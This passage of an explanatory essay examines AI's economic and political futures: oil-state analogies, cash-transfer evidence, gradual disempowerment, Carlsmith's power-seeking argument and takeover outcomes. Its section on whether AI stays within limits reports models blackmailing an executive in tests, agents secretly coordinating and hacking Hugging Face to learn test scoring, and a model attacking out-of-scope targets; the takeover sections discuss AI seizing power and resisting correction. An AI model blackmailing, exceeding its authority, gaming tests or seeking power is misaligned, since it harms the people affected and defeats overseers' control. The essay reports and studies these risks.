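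In June 2026, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", as NDTV Profit's *Hypergrowth Or Hyper-Inequality?* reports. He wanted governments to consider universal capital accounts and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, according to Yeniçağ's *Anthropic'in üst düzey yöneticisinden kritik yapay zeka çağrısı*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay in which he called for slower progress, he still expected "a world of abundance".

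### States that live on oil

Some governments already have large incomes that require little work from their citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded by a resource such as oil instead of by taxes on its people's work. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine used such states to predict the effects of AI, and called the outcome they predicted the "intelligence curse".

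One argument is that governments have a financial reason to look after people. Educated and healthy workers pay more tax, so a government that depends on taxes gains by building schools and hospitals. Companies train their staff for a similar reason. A ruler with oil money can neglect all this and stay rich. If AI did nearly all the work, every government and company would be in that ruler's position, because a dollar spent on a data centre would earn more than a dollar spent on a school.

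Places with oil have treated people very differently.

| | What citizens receive | Political rights | Treatment of non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Public services and pensions, partly from an oil fund | Free elections | Legal residents use most services and can vote locally after three years |
| Alaska | A yearly dividend, $1,000 in 2025 | Free elections | Permanent residents and refugees receive the dividend too |
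| Kuwait | Free health care, cheap power, housing support and state jobs, with no income tax | The emir suspended parliament in 2024 | Foreigners are about two-thirds of residents and receive little beyond their wages |
| Equatorial Guinea | Very little | The same president since 1979 | Police have repeatedly rounded up and deported African migrants |

Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and the government's rule allows it to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year. But most Norwegian adults have jobs and their taxes pay for much of the state, so Norway does not show what a government does when it no longer needs workers. Alaska's dividend of $1,000 is too small to live on, and the same sum bought more than three times as much when the state first paid it in 1982. The governor vetoed about half of the dividend in 2016, and the state's supreme court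 ruled the next year that residents had no constitutional right to it.

Kuwait and Equatorial Guinea are closer to the case Drago and Laine fear. Oil brings in about nine-tenths of the Kuwaiti government's revenue, and foreigners do most of the work outside government offices. Yet Kuwaiti citizens live far better than the migrants. A ruler may therefore share wealth with people whose work he does not need, at least if he wants the loyalty of their group. In January 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, Kuwait's emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) to every citizen and more than a year of free basic food. The gift officially marked a set of national anniversaries, but fear of unrest was probably also a reason.

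Oil made Kuwaitis comfortable, but they lost some of their political power. Before oil, the ruling family lived partly on customs duties from the town's merchants and had to consult them. The political scientist Jill Crystal argues that once oil made these duties unnecessary, the merchants gave up much of their say in government in return for a share of the oil money. Since 2024 the government has also taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had married Kuwaiti men.

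Foreign companies found large oilfields off Equatorial Guinea in the mid-1990s, and the country's average income was briefly the highest in mainland Africa, but most people stayed poor. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the government had spent only a few per cent of its budget on health and education in the years with available figures. A French court convicted the president's son, who is also the vice-president, of buying a Paris mansion and a fleet of sports cars with embezzled money.

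### Whether oil causes autocracy

Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship long before it had oil, so its politics might have been as bad without it. Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic in general. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and reported in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their rulers could use the income to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that such comparisons mix up cause and effect, because a badly governed country builds few other industries and so depends more on oil. They followed individual countries over many decades and did not find that governments became more autocratic as resource income grew.

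Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and started to keep most of the profits. If they are right, who receives the money matters more than the oil itself. By the same reasoning, AI owned by a dictator's government would be more dangerous than AI owned by competing firms. Many researchers think oil helps autocrats stay in power, but there is less support for the claim that it destroys established democracies.

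The institutions these places had before the income arrived seem to explain much of the difference between them. Norwegians had elected their parliament for generations when drillers found a major oilfield in 1969, and they had honest civil servants to manage the revenue. Botswana was poor when prospectors found its diamonds in 1967, but it already held elections and had a tradition of public assemblies where chiefs consulted their people. It spent much of the money on schools and roads. But such institutions do not always last. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while relying on oil income, and then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

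This gives voters in today's democracies a reason to secure their share before they lose their jobs. They would still be in a weaker position than Norwegians were, because oil never made Norwegians' work unnecessary. They would have to rely on their votes for protection, because they could no longer strike and the government would no longer need their taxes.

### Who would be included

If AI's owners and computers stayed concentrated in a few countries, voters there could tax them, but people elsewhere would depend on cheap products or foreign generosity. Other countries could tax AI companies' local sales, but a powerful government may object. In June 2025, Canada cancelled a tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

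Foreign aid is a rough measure of how generous countries are. Governments on the main committee of rich donors gave 0.33 per cent of their national income in 2024, and they spent over a tenth of that on refugees inside their own countries. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the United Nations' target of 0.7 per cent. The donors gave over half a per cent in the early 1960s, when they were much poorer, although much of that went to colonies and former colonies. In 2025 the United States dismantled its main aid agency, and Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent.

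If these shares stayed the same, growth would increase aid, but not by enough to support everyone. Suppose American output grew tenfold, from about $30 trillion to $300 trillion, and the country gave 0.22 per cent of it in aid, as it did in 2024. People abroad would receive about $84 a year each. Giving them $5,000 each would take about 13 per cent of American output. Poor countries could meanwhile lose the money that migrants send home, most of which comes from wages. The World Bank estimated that migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than three times as much as official aid.

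Rivalry could make rich countries more generous. Amodei suggested in 2024 that democracies should offer AI's benefits to other countries in return for support against authoritarian rivals. The United States gave about 1 per cent of its output a year to western Europe under the Marshall Plan, when it feared Soviet influence there. A country that shared for this reason might stop once it had no rivals.

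Useful products can spread without generosity if they are cheap to make. Mobile phones reached most of Africa through ordinary trade, and AI medical advice could spread the same way. Scarce products may arrive late in poor countries. At the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a Covid vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries. People in poor countries could end up with excellent software and better health but little income. Abundance seems considerably more likely to be shared within a few countries than across the whole world.

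### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

People with a secure income would have to decide what to do with their time. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought people might then work fifteen hours a week, mainly because they would find it hard to stop altogether.

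He was right about income, which has risen about fivefold per person in Britain, but British full-time employees still work more than 35 hours a week. Tabarrok told Fortune (2026) that Americans' yearly working hours had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. If their hours kept falling by the same percentage each year, Americans would take more than 250 years to reach fifteen hours a week.

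People kept working partly because their pay rose. A worker who takes an hour off gives up what she could have earned in it, so higher wages make free time more expensive, even as they make it easier to afford. People also found new things to buy, and took much of their extra leisure as longer schooling and retirement instead of shorter weeks. They cared about rank, too. Keynes himself distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from needs that they satisfy only by rising above others, and he thought the second kind might have no limit.

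His forecast failed, but people might still stop working after full automation. If an hour's work earned almost nothing, the main reason for working long hours would disappear.

### What people do with free money

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials of cash payments. From late 2020 it gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low or moderate incomes.

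Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that the larger payment lowered the share of people working or looking for work by about 2 percentage points and cut working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Each year, recipients earned about $1,500 less than the comparison group, equal to 13 per cent of the extra $11,400 they received. They spent more time on leisure and did not find noticeably better jobs. Sarah Miller and colleagues found that the money reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but that these gains had faded by the second.

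In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised adults in 44 villages about $22 a month for twelve years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that after two years, recipients worked no less overall, and many had moved from wage labour into their own small businesses. This finding does not support the fear that giving people money makes them idle. But the payments were too small to live on comfortably, so nearly everyone still had a reason to work.

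Lottery prizes can be much larger. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 earned about $1,100 a year less. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though their day-to-day happiness and mental health had changed little. But a prize makes winners richer than their neighbours, which an allowance paid to everyone would not do.

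### Life without a job

Studies of unemployment are more worrying. When the only factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and other researchers found that villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had more time to read. Men lost track of time and walked more slowly. Poverty and fear probably caused some of this, but Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) used German data to show that unemployment lowers life satisfaction far more than the lost income can explain.

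Part of the harm of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what others expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their incomes and daily lives hardly changed, but they became much more satisfied, apparently because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurt British people less when more of those around them were also out of work. If almost nobody had a job, people might feel little shame about not having one.

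Retirement has mixed effects. Aspen Gorry and colleagues (2018) found that it made Americans more satisfied and eventually healthier. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that deaths among American men rose by about 2 per cent just after they turned 62, when many claim a pension and stop working. Retired people can look back on a career, which young people in an automated economy could not do.

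Rudolf and Florence, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, point to groups that lived well without needing to earn a living, including the wealthy French who met in salons and the Victorian upper class, some of whom did serious science. These people also had high rank, and servants did their housework. Machines could replace the servants, but they could not put everybody in the upper class. Another of their examples, the Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert, lasts only about a week, and many who attend have jobs to return to.

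*Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) describes a choice between replacing only lost income, as a basic income would, and protecting jobs because they give people meaning, as a job guarantee would. A guaranteed job might not give a worker much meaning if she knew that a machine could do it better and that the government had kept it going for her sake. The economist Tyler Cowen expects more leisure, but he thinks the coming years will be so dramatic that people will have more meaning than they can easily handle. That may be true of the transition, but we can infer little from it about a settled world a century later.

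On this evidence, most people could probably live well without paid work if their income were secure and nobody looked down on them for it. Some would do badly, as some retired people do now. No study has followed a whole society in which children grew up expecting never to be needed at work, so this conclusion is much less certain than the finding that modest payments do not make people stop working.

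### Desires that plenty cannot satisfy

Food, medicine, housing and entertainment would become easier to provide, but positional goods such as status would not. Rudolf and Florence accept that people whose other needs are met often compete fiercely for status, and argue that a free society should let them. That seems reasonable when they compete at chess or gardening, but it would be riskier if they competed for followers or for command of machines.

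Other desires are for particular people or places. Two men may love the same woman, and two nations may claim the same holy city, however rich they all are. Many people also want others to need them. A mother might enjoy teaching her son to read, but he might learn faster from a machine and prefer it. She could still teach him, but she would know he did not need her to.

If human nature does not change, people will also still want to dominate others and dislike being dominated themselves. A fair constitution that gave everyone an equal vote could satisfy the wish not to be dominated, but it could not satisfy everyone who wanted to rule. A generous allowance would not remove that ambition, and it might even give ambitious people more time to pursue it.

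## AI systems end up in control

In every future described so far, some people still decide what AI systems do, whether as owners, rulers or voters. AI systems could end up making those decisions instead. They might seize control against human wishes (AI takeover), or people might hand over one role after another until they could not take them back (gradual disempowerment). Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count both as takeover and give a reason to expect each. People may hand over control because firms and governments gain by delegating decisions to faster systems, and AI systems may seize it because power is useful for almost any aim. Delegation would also make a seizure easier, since a system that already ran the ports and the army would need to take over little else.

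### Giving up control without deciding to

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions have also always needed people's work and thought, so one that ruined its people would eventually ruin itself. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

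Suppose a company imports coffee and employs thirty buyers. At first, an AI system recommends purchases and a buyer approves each one. Then a rival lets its system buy without approval, and that system accepts good offers within a second, while the first company's buyers are still reading them. The first company drops its approvals too. It also stops training young buyers, and after twenty years nobody there can tell a good contract from a bad one. The directors can still overrule the system, but they usually lose money when they do, and the shareholders replace directors who do it often. By then, AI systems also run the farms, ships and banks that the company deals with.

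Nobody in this example has lost a legal right, and the company may be richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people remain well off but lose influence over the economy. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer get what they need. American consumers now account for about 70 per cent of spending in their economy, but that share would fall if they lost their wages and had no other income to replace them. Companies that sell mainly to other automated companies could then outbid farmers for land and energy. The coffee importer's system might turn a plantation into a solar farm, because its owners told it to make a profit.

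*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford the basics. It concludes that, because the harm would come from many systems acting at once, much of the protection would have to come from managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

AI systems could end up in control of a state in the same way. Suppose a democracy lets AI systems process benefit claims and draft regulations. The systems are quicker than officials and take no bribes, so voters approve. As companies automate, most tax revenue comes from machines, and the government loses a financial reason to educate its people, as has happened in some oil states. A foreign rival lets AI direct its air defences, so this country does too. Ministers begin to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write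 them and what the existing laws mean. Eventually the laws become too complex for any lawyer to follow unaided. Voters can still replace the ministers, but the new ones depend on the same systems and cannot judge their advice. If people protest, an automated police force may be able to predict and prevent demonstrations.

Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change as well. Until now, ideas have needed human minds to spread, so ideas that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear too. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation. A harmless early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now imitate Sydney with very little prompting.

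People would presumably try to use one institution to repair another, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this can just move the problem. If the state taxed the machines and supported everyone, people would keep their incomes but depend on the state for them, a weakness that shared abundance has too. Companies that profit from automation could also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and they do not think aligning each AI system would be enough. The coffee importer shows why, since its system did what its owners wanted at every step.

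### Why owners and rulers could lose control too

Some people hope that owning shares in AI companies will protect them. Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that it would do so only for a while. He pictures an automated society as a pyramid. Machines at the bottom do all the work, the state at the top enforces property rights, and a thin layer of owners in between does nothing that the machines or the state need. The owners have legal titles but no army. In a war for survival, the state would take their factories, and the machines would keep working as before.

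Rulers would lose control next. They have to sleep, and they would have only a fraction of the information their AI systems had. A state whose AI could answer an attack while the president slept would have an advantage over one whose AI had to wait. Borretti expects states that keep people in charge to lose to states that do not, until leaders only choose from options that machines have listed.

The argument depends heavily on human abilities staying fixed. If an AI system thought a thousand times faster than a person, it could do the equivalent of eleven months of human planning while a minister slept for eight hours. In chess, people were once useful supervisors of computers. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs are already so strong that a human partner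 now adds little or nothing.

One objection is that aligned AI could represent its owners faithfully. A child with a trust fund cannot supervise her trustees, but she can still benefit from their decisions. An owner could tell an AI system what she wanted and let it work out the details at full speed. She would then lose ground to competitors only because of what the system spent on her and other people, and that loss might be small. Suppose one state reinvests all its output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while an otherwise identical state spends 1 per cent of its output on its people. By the formula used for the two families with different saving habits, the first state's economy will be only 16 per cent larger than the second's after 50 years. If the second state spends 10 per cent, the first's economy will be 4.5 times as large. A state could therefore spend a modest share of its output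 on people despite strong competition, though even a small share might be a serious disadvantage in a close war.

Borretti doubts that a superintelligence would be content to serve people forever. He thinks it would regard its obligations to them as a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder regards a compulsion. This is a doubt about whether alignment can last, because a system that abandoned its obligations would no longer be aligned. His more convincing reply is that even if alignment worked perfectly, people would be at the mercy of systems they could not resist. Aligned systems could therefore look after their owners' interests without leaving the owners in control.

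Another objection is that the law protects weak owners. Infants and very old people keep their property even though they could not defend it by force. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that machines would have reason to respect human property because they would rely on the same laws to deal with one another. Borretti replies that states respect property because people work and invest more when they can keep the proceeds, whereas an aligned machine would work just as hard after the state seized it. Those who enforce the law can also decide whom it covers. American courts protected settlers' farms while the government took land from Native Americans, often in violation of treaties.

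Law has sometimes succeeded in slowing machines down. In May 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in a major futures market stopped the slide, and regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares. Because the pauses applied to everyone in the market, no trader lost out to a faster rival. Countries have no regulator above them, so Borretti's argument is more persuasive about armies than about companies within one country.

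### Backlash and collapse

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of a gradual loss of control for leaving out resistance. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe the pressures that would reduce people's influence but none that would restore it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

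He also expects countries to diverge, so people might lose influence in some and keep it in others. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party has enough control over the economy to slow the spread of AI.

Jedlička adds that people may respond to advanced AI before it arrives. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction that machines will rule could instead frighten people into preventing that outcome. Jedlička calls a sudden social change of this kind a "social singularity". It might stop AI development, or it might start a violent conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost theirs to it.

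Society could also break down before machines were able to run it. Jedlička discusses an account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment weaken institutions until they collapse. If AI still needed people to run its power stations and chip factories, such a collapse would do people terrible harm but would also end AI's growing influence.

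Backlash makes a smooth decline unlikely, but it might not change the outcome. The English machine-breakers did not prevent mechanisation. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance to make protest less effective, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. People can still strike and refuse orders now, but a movement that began after machines ran the army might have no way to win. Differences between countries would help only if the cautious ones could defend themselves against those that had automated everything.

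### Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover

AI systems could take control even if people never meant to give up any. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) considers systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any aim, so a system whose aims had gone wrong would have a reason to seek them. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with radioactive fallout from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

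He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability (%) | Probability that all premises so far are true (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65 | 65 |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80 | 52 |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than systems that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40 | 20.8 |
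| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 13.5 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 | 5.4 |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95 | 5.1 |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In a note added in May 2022, he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The original figure is very sensitive to its inputs, and low and high guesses for the premises gave him results from about 1 to 40 per cent. It also allows for the possibility that nobody can build such systems by 2070. If AI keeps advancing until people can build them, the first premise is true, and his original figures give about 8 per cent (5.1 ÷ 0.65).

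Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if, as critics often object, the premises are not independent. However, people find it hard to make that assumption fully, and failing to do so can make the result too low, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Considered separately, each premise has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. But the chance that all three are true is 36.5 per cent (half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³), because if premise 3 is true, alignment is probably hard, which makes premises 4 and 5 much more likely as well.

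Carlsmith also discusses what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, so Carlsmith regards his result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. But he also thinks his estimate could be too high, because detailed predictions about the distant future are usually wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it.

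He does not assume that a system seeking power would get it. The system would need computing power, money, and either human helpers or automated factories, while people would have AI systems of their own to defend them. He expects smaller failures to come first and lead to recalls, new laws or even bans, as accidents did with nuclear power. These corrections might fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from accidents, or if safe systems cost more or worked less well, which would give careless developers an advantage. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years and seek power only once people could no longer stop it.

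Growiec and Prettner add the danger that an AI system could take over with good aims and go wrong later. Suppose its factories gave off a chemical that doctors later found to be poisonous. If the system resisted any change to its aims, people could not make it stop. Let *p*₁ be the chance that people build AI able to do all valuable work, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, *p*₃ the chance that its aims are wrong from the start, and *p*₄ the chance that nobody can correct its aims if they prove wrong later. The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

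*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If each of the four probabilities is one half, the result is about 19 per cent, a third of which comes from systems that began with good aims. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations.

### Whether AI systems stay within their limits

Experiments and incidents in 2025 and 2026 provide some direct evidence about AI acting outside its authority. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers jobs in fictional companies, then created a conflict between the model's position or goal and the company's plans. In one test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of runs. Instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and knew of no similar case in real use.

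In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

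More capable AI systems do not necessarily stay within their limits more reliably. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some of its safeguards switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend. But OpenAI later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

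These cases make it hard to argue that AI systems will stay within their limits by default, but they are weaker evidence about who will be in control in the long run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to do well in a test, not to gain lasting power. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI then paused some of its training, so people could still correct the problem. Such corrections would not stop gradual disempowerment, in which people keep giving AI systems more authority and the systems may stay within it.

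### Extinction, dependence or coexistence

People might survive losing control, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a powerful AI with no concern for people would probably destroy them. His reasons are that people use land, energy and materials that the AI could use for something else, and that they might build a rival AI. Killing everyone would be an easier way to prevent a rival than watching everyone forever.

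In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, because nearly all the matter and energy it could use is in space. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. He also guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion by about a month. An AI that cared even very slightly about people might therefore spare them. Christiano thinks AI might have some such concern, since people often care a little about the wishes of creatures that have no power over them. Even so, he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent.

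A perfectly indifferent AI would have no reason to give up even a billionth of its resources for people. So the disagreement is mainly about whether AI would care slightly about people, and whether it would care in the right way. Soares accepts that people might live well if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources to give them what they really wanted, but he expects most forms of slight concern to go wrong. Dog lovers, for instance, have bred some dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. Those who could help by giving up little also don't always do so. Rich countries have never offered the half a per cent of world output that could end extreme poverty, although that share is five million times as large as a billionth.

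An AI might also kill people for practical reasons while taking over, even if it did not want them extinct. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, calls the subject very speculative. He also thinks people should act much the same now whether they expect a takeover to kill a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths.

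People who survived the takeover might still die out later. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* optimistically assumes that AI systems are fairly kind at first and that Earth becomes a protected zone. It still predicts that most biological humans will be dead within 10 to 80 years, because AI systems can copy and alter themselves, and those that take the most resources will multiply fastest. If one system in a million began to double its numbers every year while the rest stayed as they were, its copies would outnumber all the others after 20 years. Once such systems had used up the rest of the solar system, they would want Earth as well.

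According to the essay, the kinder systems might foresee the danger and agree to prevent it, but they would have to do so before the greedier ones outnumbered them. One reader pointed out that a region of space might be impossible to conquer, in which case people could keep Earth even if they lost everything else. Nobody knows whether defence will be that much easier than attack, so the forecast of a few decades is little more than a guess.

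People might also survive for a long time as dependants of AI systems. Another reader compared this to being a family's dog, which may be loved and pampered but has no say in whether the family moves house. Borretti considers even a very comfortable cage a disaster. Someone who has no influence over her government now might reasonably disagree, since she would gain good health and plenty of food. If human nature does not change, many people would resent having masters, though perhaps less if the masters rarely interfered. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, provided that people knowingly choose to do it.

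Coexistence would leave people with more freedom, because they would govern themselves on part or all of Earth while AI systems controlled everything else. Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar in North America, where many Indigenous cultures are flourishing but have little influence over the countries around them. Carlsmith doubts that people could share the world safely for long with AI systems that had already seized some power, because systems with long-term aims would keep trying to gain more.

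Coexistence would be easier if people and machines did not need the same things. Chimpanzees and gorillas have survived, though only in small numbers, partly because they did not compete directly with our ancestors. Machines need neither air nor farmland and could eventually do most of their work in space. But their first factories and power stations will be on Earth, so people would be in the greatest danger early on, and again if the machines ever ran out of room elsewhere.

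## People destroy what they have built

People could also destroy civilisation with AI systems that obey every order. A government might use machines it fully controlled to start a war, or a few people might use AI to make a weapon that once took a whole state to build.

### Old motives and new powers

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human morality has not kept up with technology. Moral motives evolved when people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know one another and had tools that could affect only what was nearby. People still care most about those close to them and about the near future, and the deaths of a million strangers do not move them a million times as much as one death. Persson and Savulescu want scientists to look for drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair. If human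 nature does not change, that remedy is unavailable and the danger they describe remains.

Persson and Savulescu (2011) begin their argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* with the claim that harming is easier than helping. They point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly any ever get the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which anyone can bring down by removing one card but which stays up only if nearly all the cards remain in place. At the extreme, someone might make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which they call "Ultimate Harm", but nobody could guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

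Technology then gives this power to more people. Suppose *N* people could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a chance *q* of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. If *q* is one in a million, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.001 per cent when ten people have the power and 63 per cent when a million do, even though each person is no more likely to cause one.

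In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the philosopher John Harris attacks an earlier version of the argument. He cites Jasper Schuringa, who tackled a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009 and probably saved them all within minutes. He adds that vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions. Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer has to be present when a threat arises, while a killer can choose when to act. The final campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country. Persson and Savulescu seem to be right about what one person can do, though organised groups have sometimes saved enormous numbers of people.

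Harris's stronger point is that carelessness also causes disasters, so kinder engineers might still have caused the one at Chernobyl. He also thinks education, law and public disapproval have already improved people morally, since they greatly reduced racism within a century. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell similarly argue that evolution gave people a morality that responds to conditions, rather than a fixed, narrow one. People tend to exclude outsiders when they see signs of disease, scarcity or attack, and can include them when institutions make life safe. The abolition of slavery and the spread of women's rights happened much too fast for genetic change to explain them. By the same reasoning, a frightened or impoverished society could lose these gains just as quickly.

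Widening most people's sympathies would not stop the rare person who wants to kill everyone. In the example with a million people, halving *q* would reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe only from 63 to 39 per cent, whereas limiting the weapon to a thousand people would reduce it to 0.1 per cent. Institutions can restrict access without changing anyone's motives. For weapons that only governments can build, Buchanan and Powell's argument matters more, because voters and officials who care about foreigners are less likely to want a war.

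### How small risks add up

As with Bostrom's cycles of collapse, a risk that seems negligible in any one year can become large over centuries. With a yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes to about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. The totals are very different if the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and then changes, as the table shows.

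| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years (%) | Within 1,000 years (%) | Within 10,000 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 10 | 63 | over 99.9 |
| Halves every century | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 7 | 21 | 37 |
| Doubles every century | 13 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

If the risk halves every century, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and humanity has about an 87 per cent chance of never suffering the catastrophe. In the third row the risk also falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. People therefore have to keep reducing the risk quickly, but they do not have to eliminate it at once. Persson and Savulescu expect the risk to rise as dangerous technology spreads, while Harris expects science to produce protection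 too.

### Whether people have become less violent

Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over most of history. England's yearly homicide rate fell from perhaps 20 per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. The worldwide death rate from war fell from almost 300 per 100,000 during the Second World War to almost 30 during the Korean War and less than 1 early in this century. Pinker credits effective government, trade, sympathy for a wider range of people and the growing use of reason, none of which requires a change in human biology.

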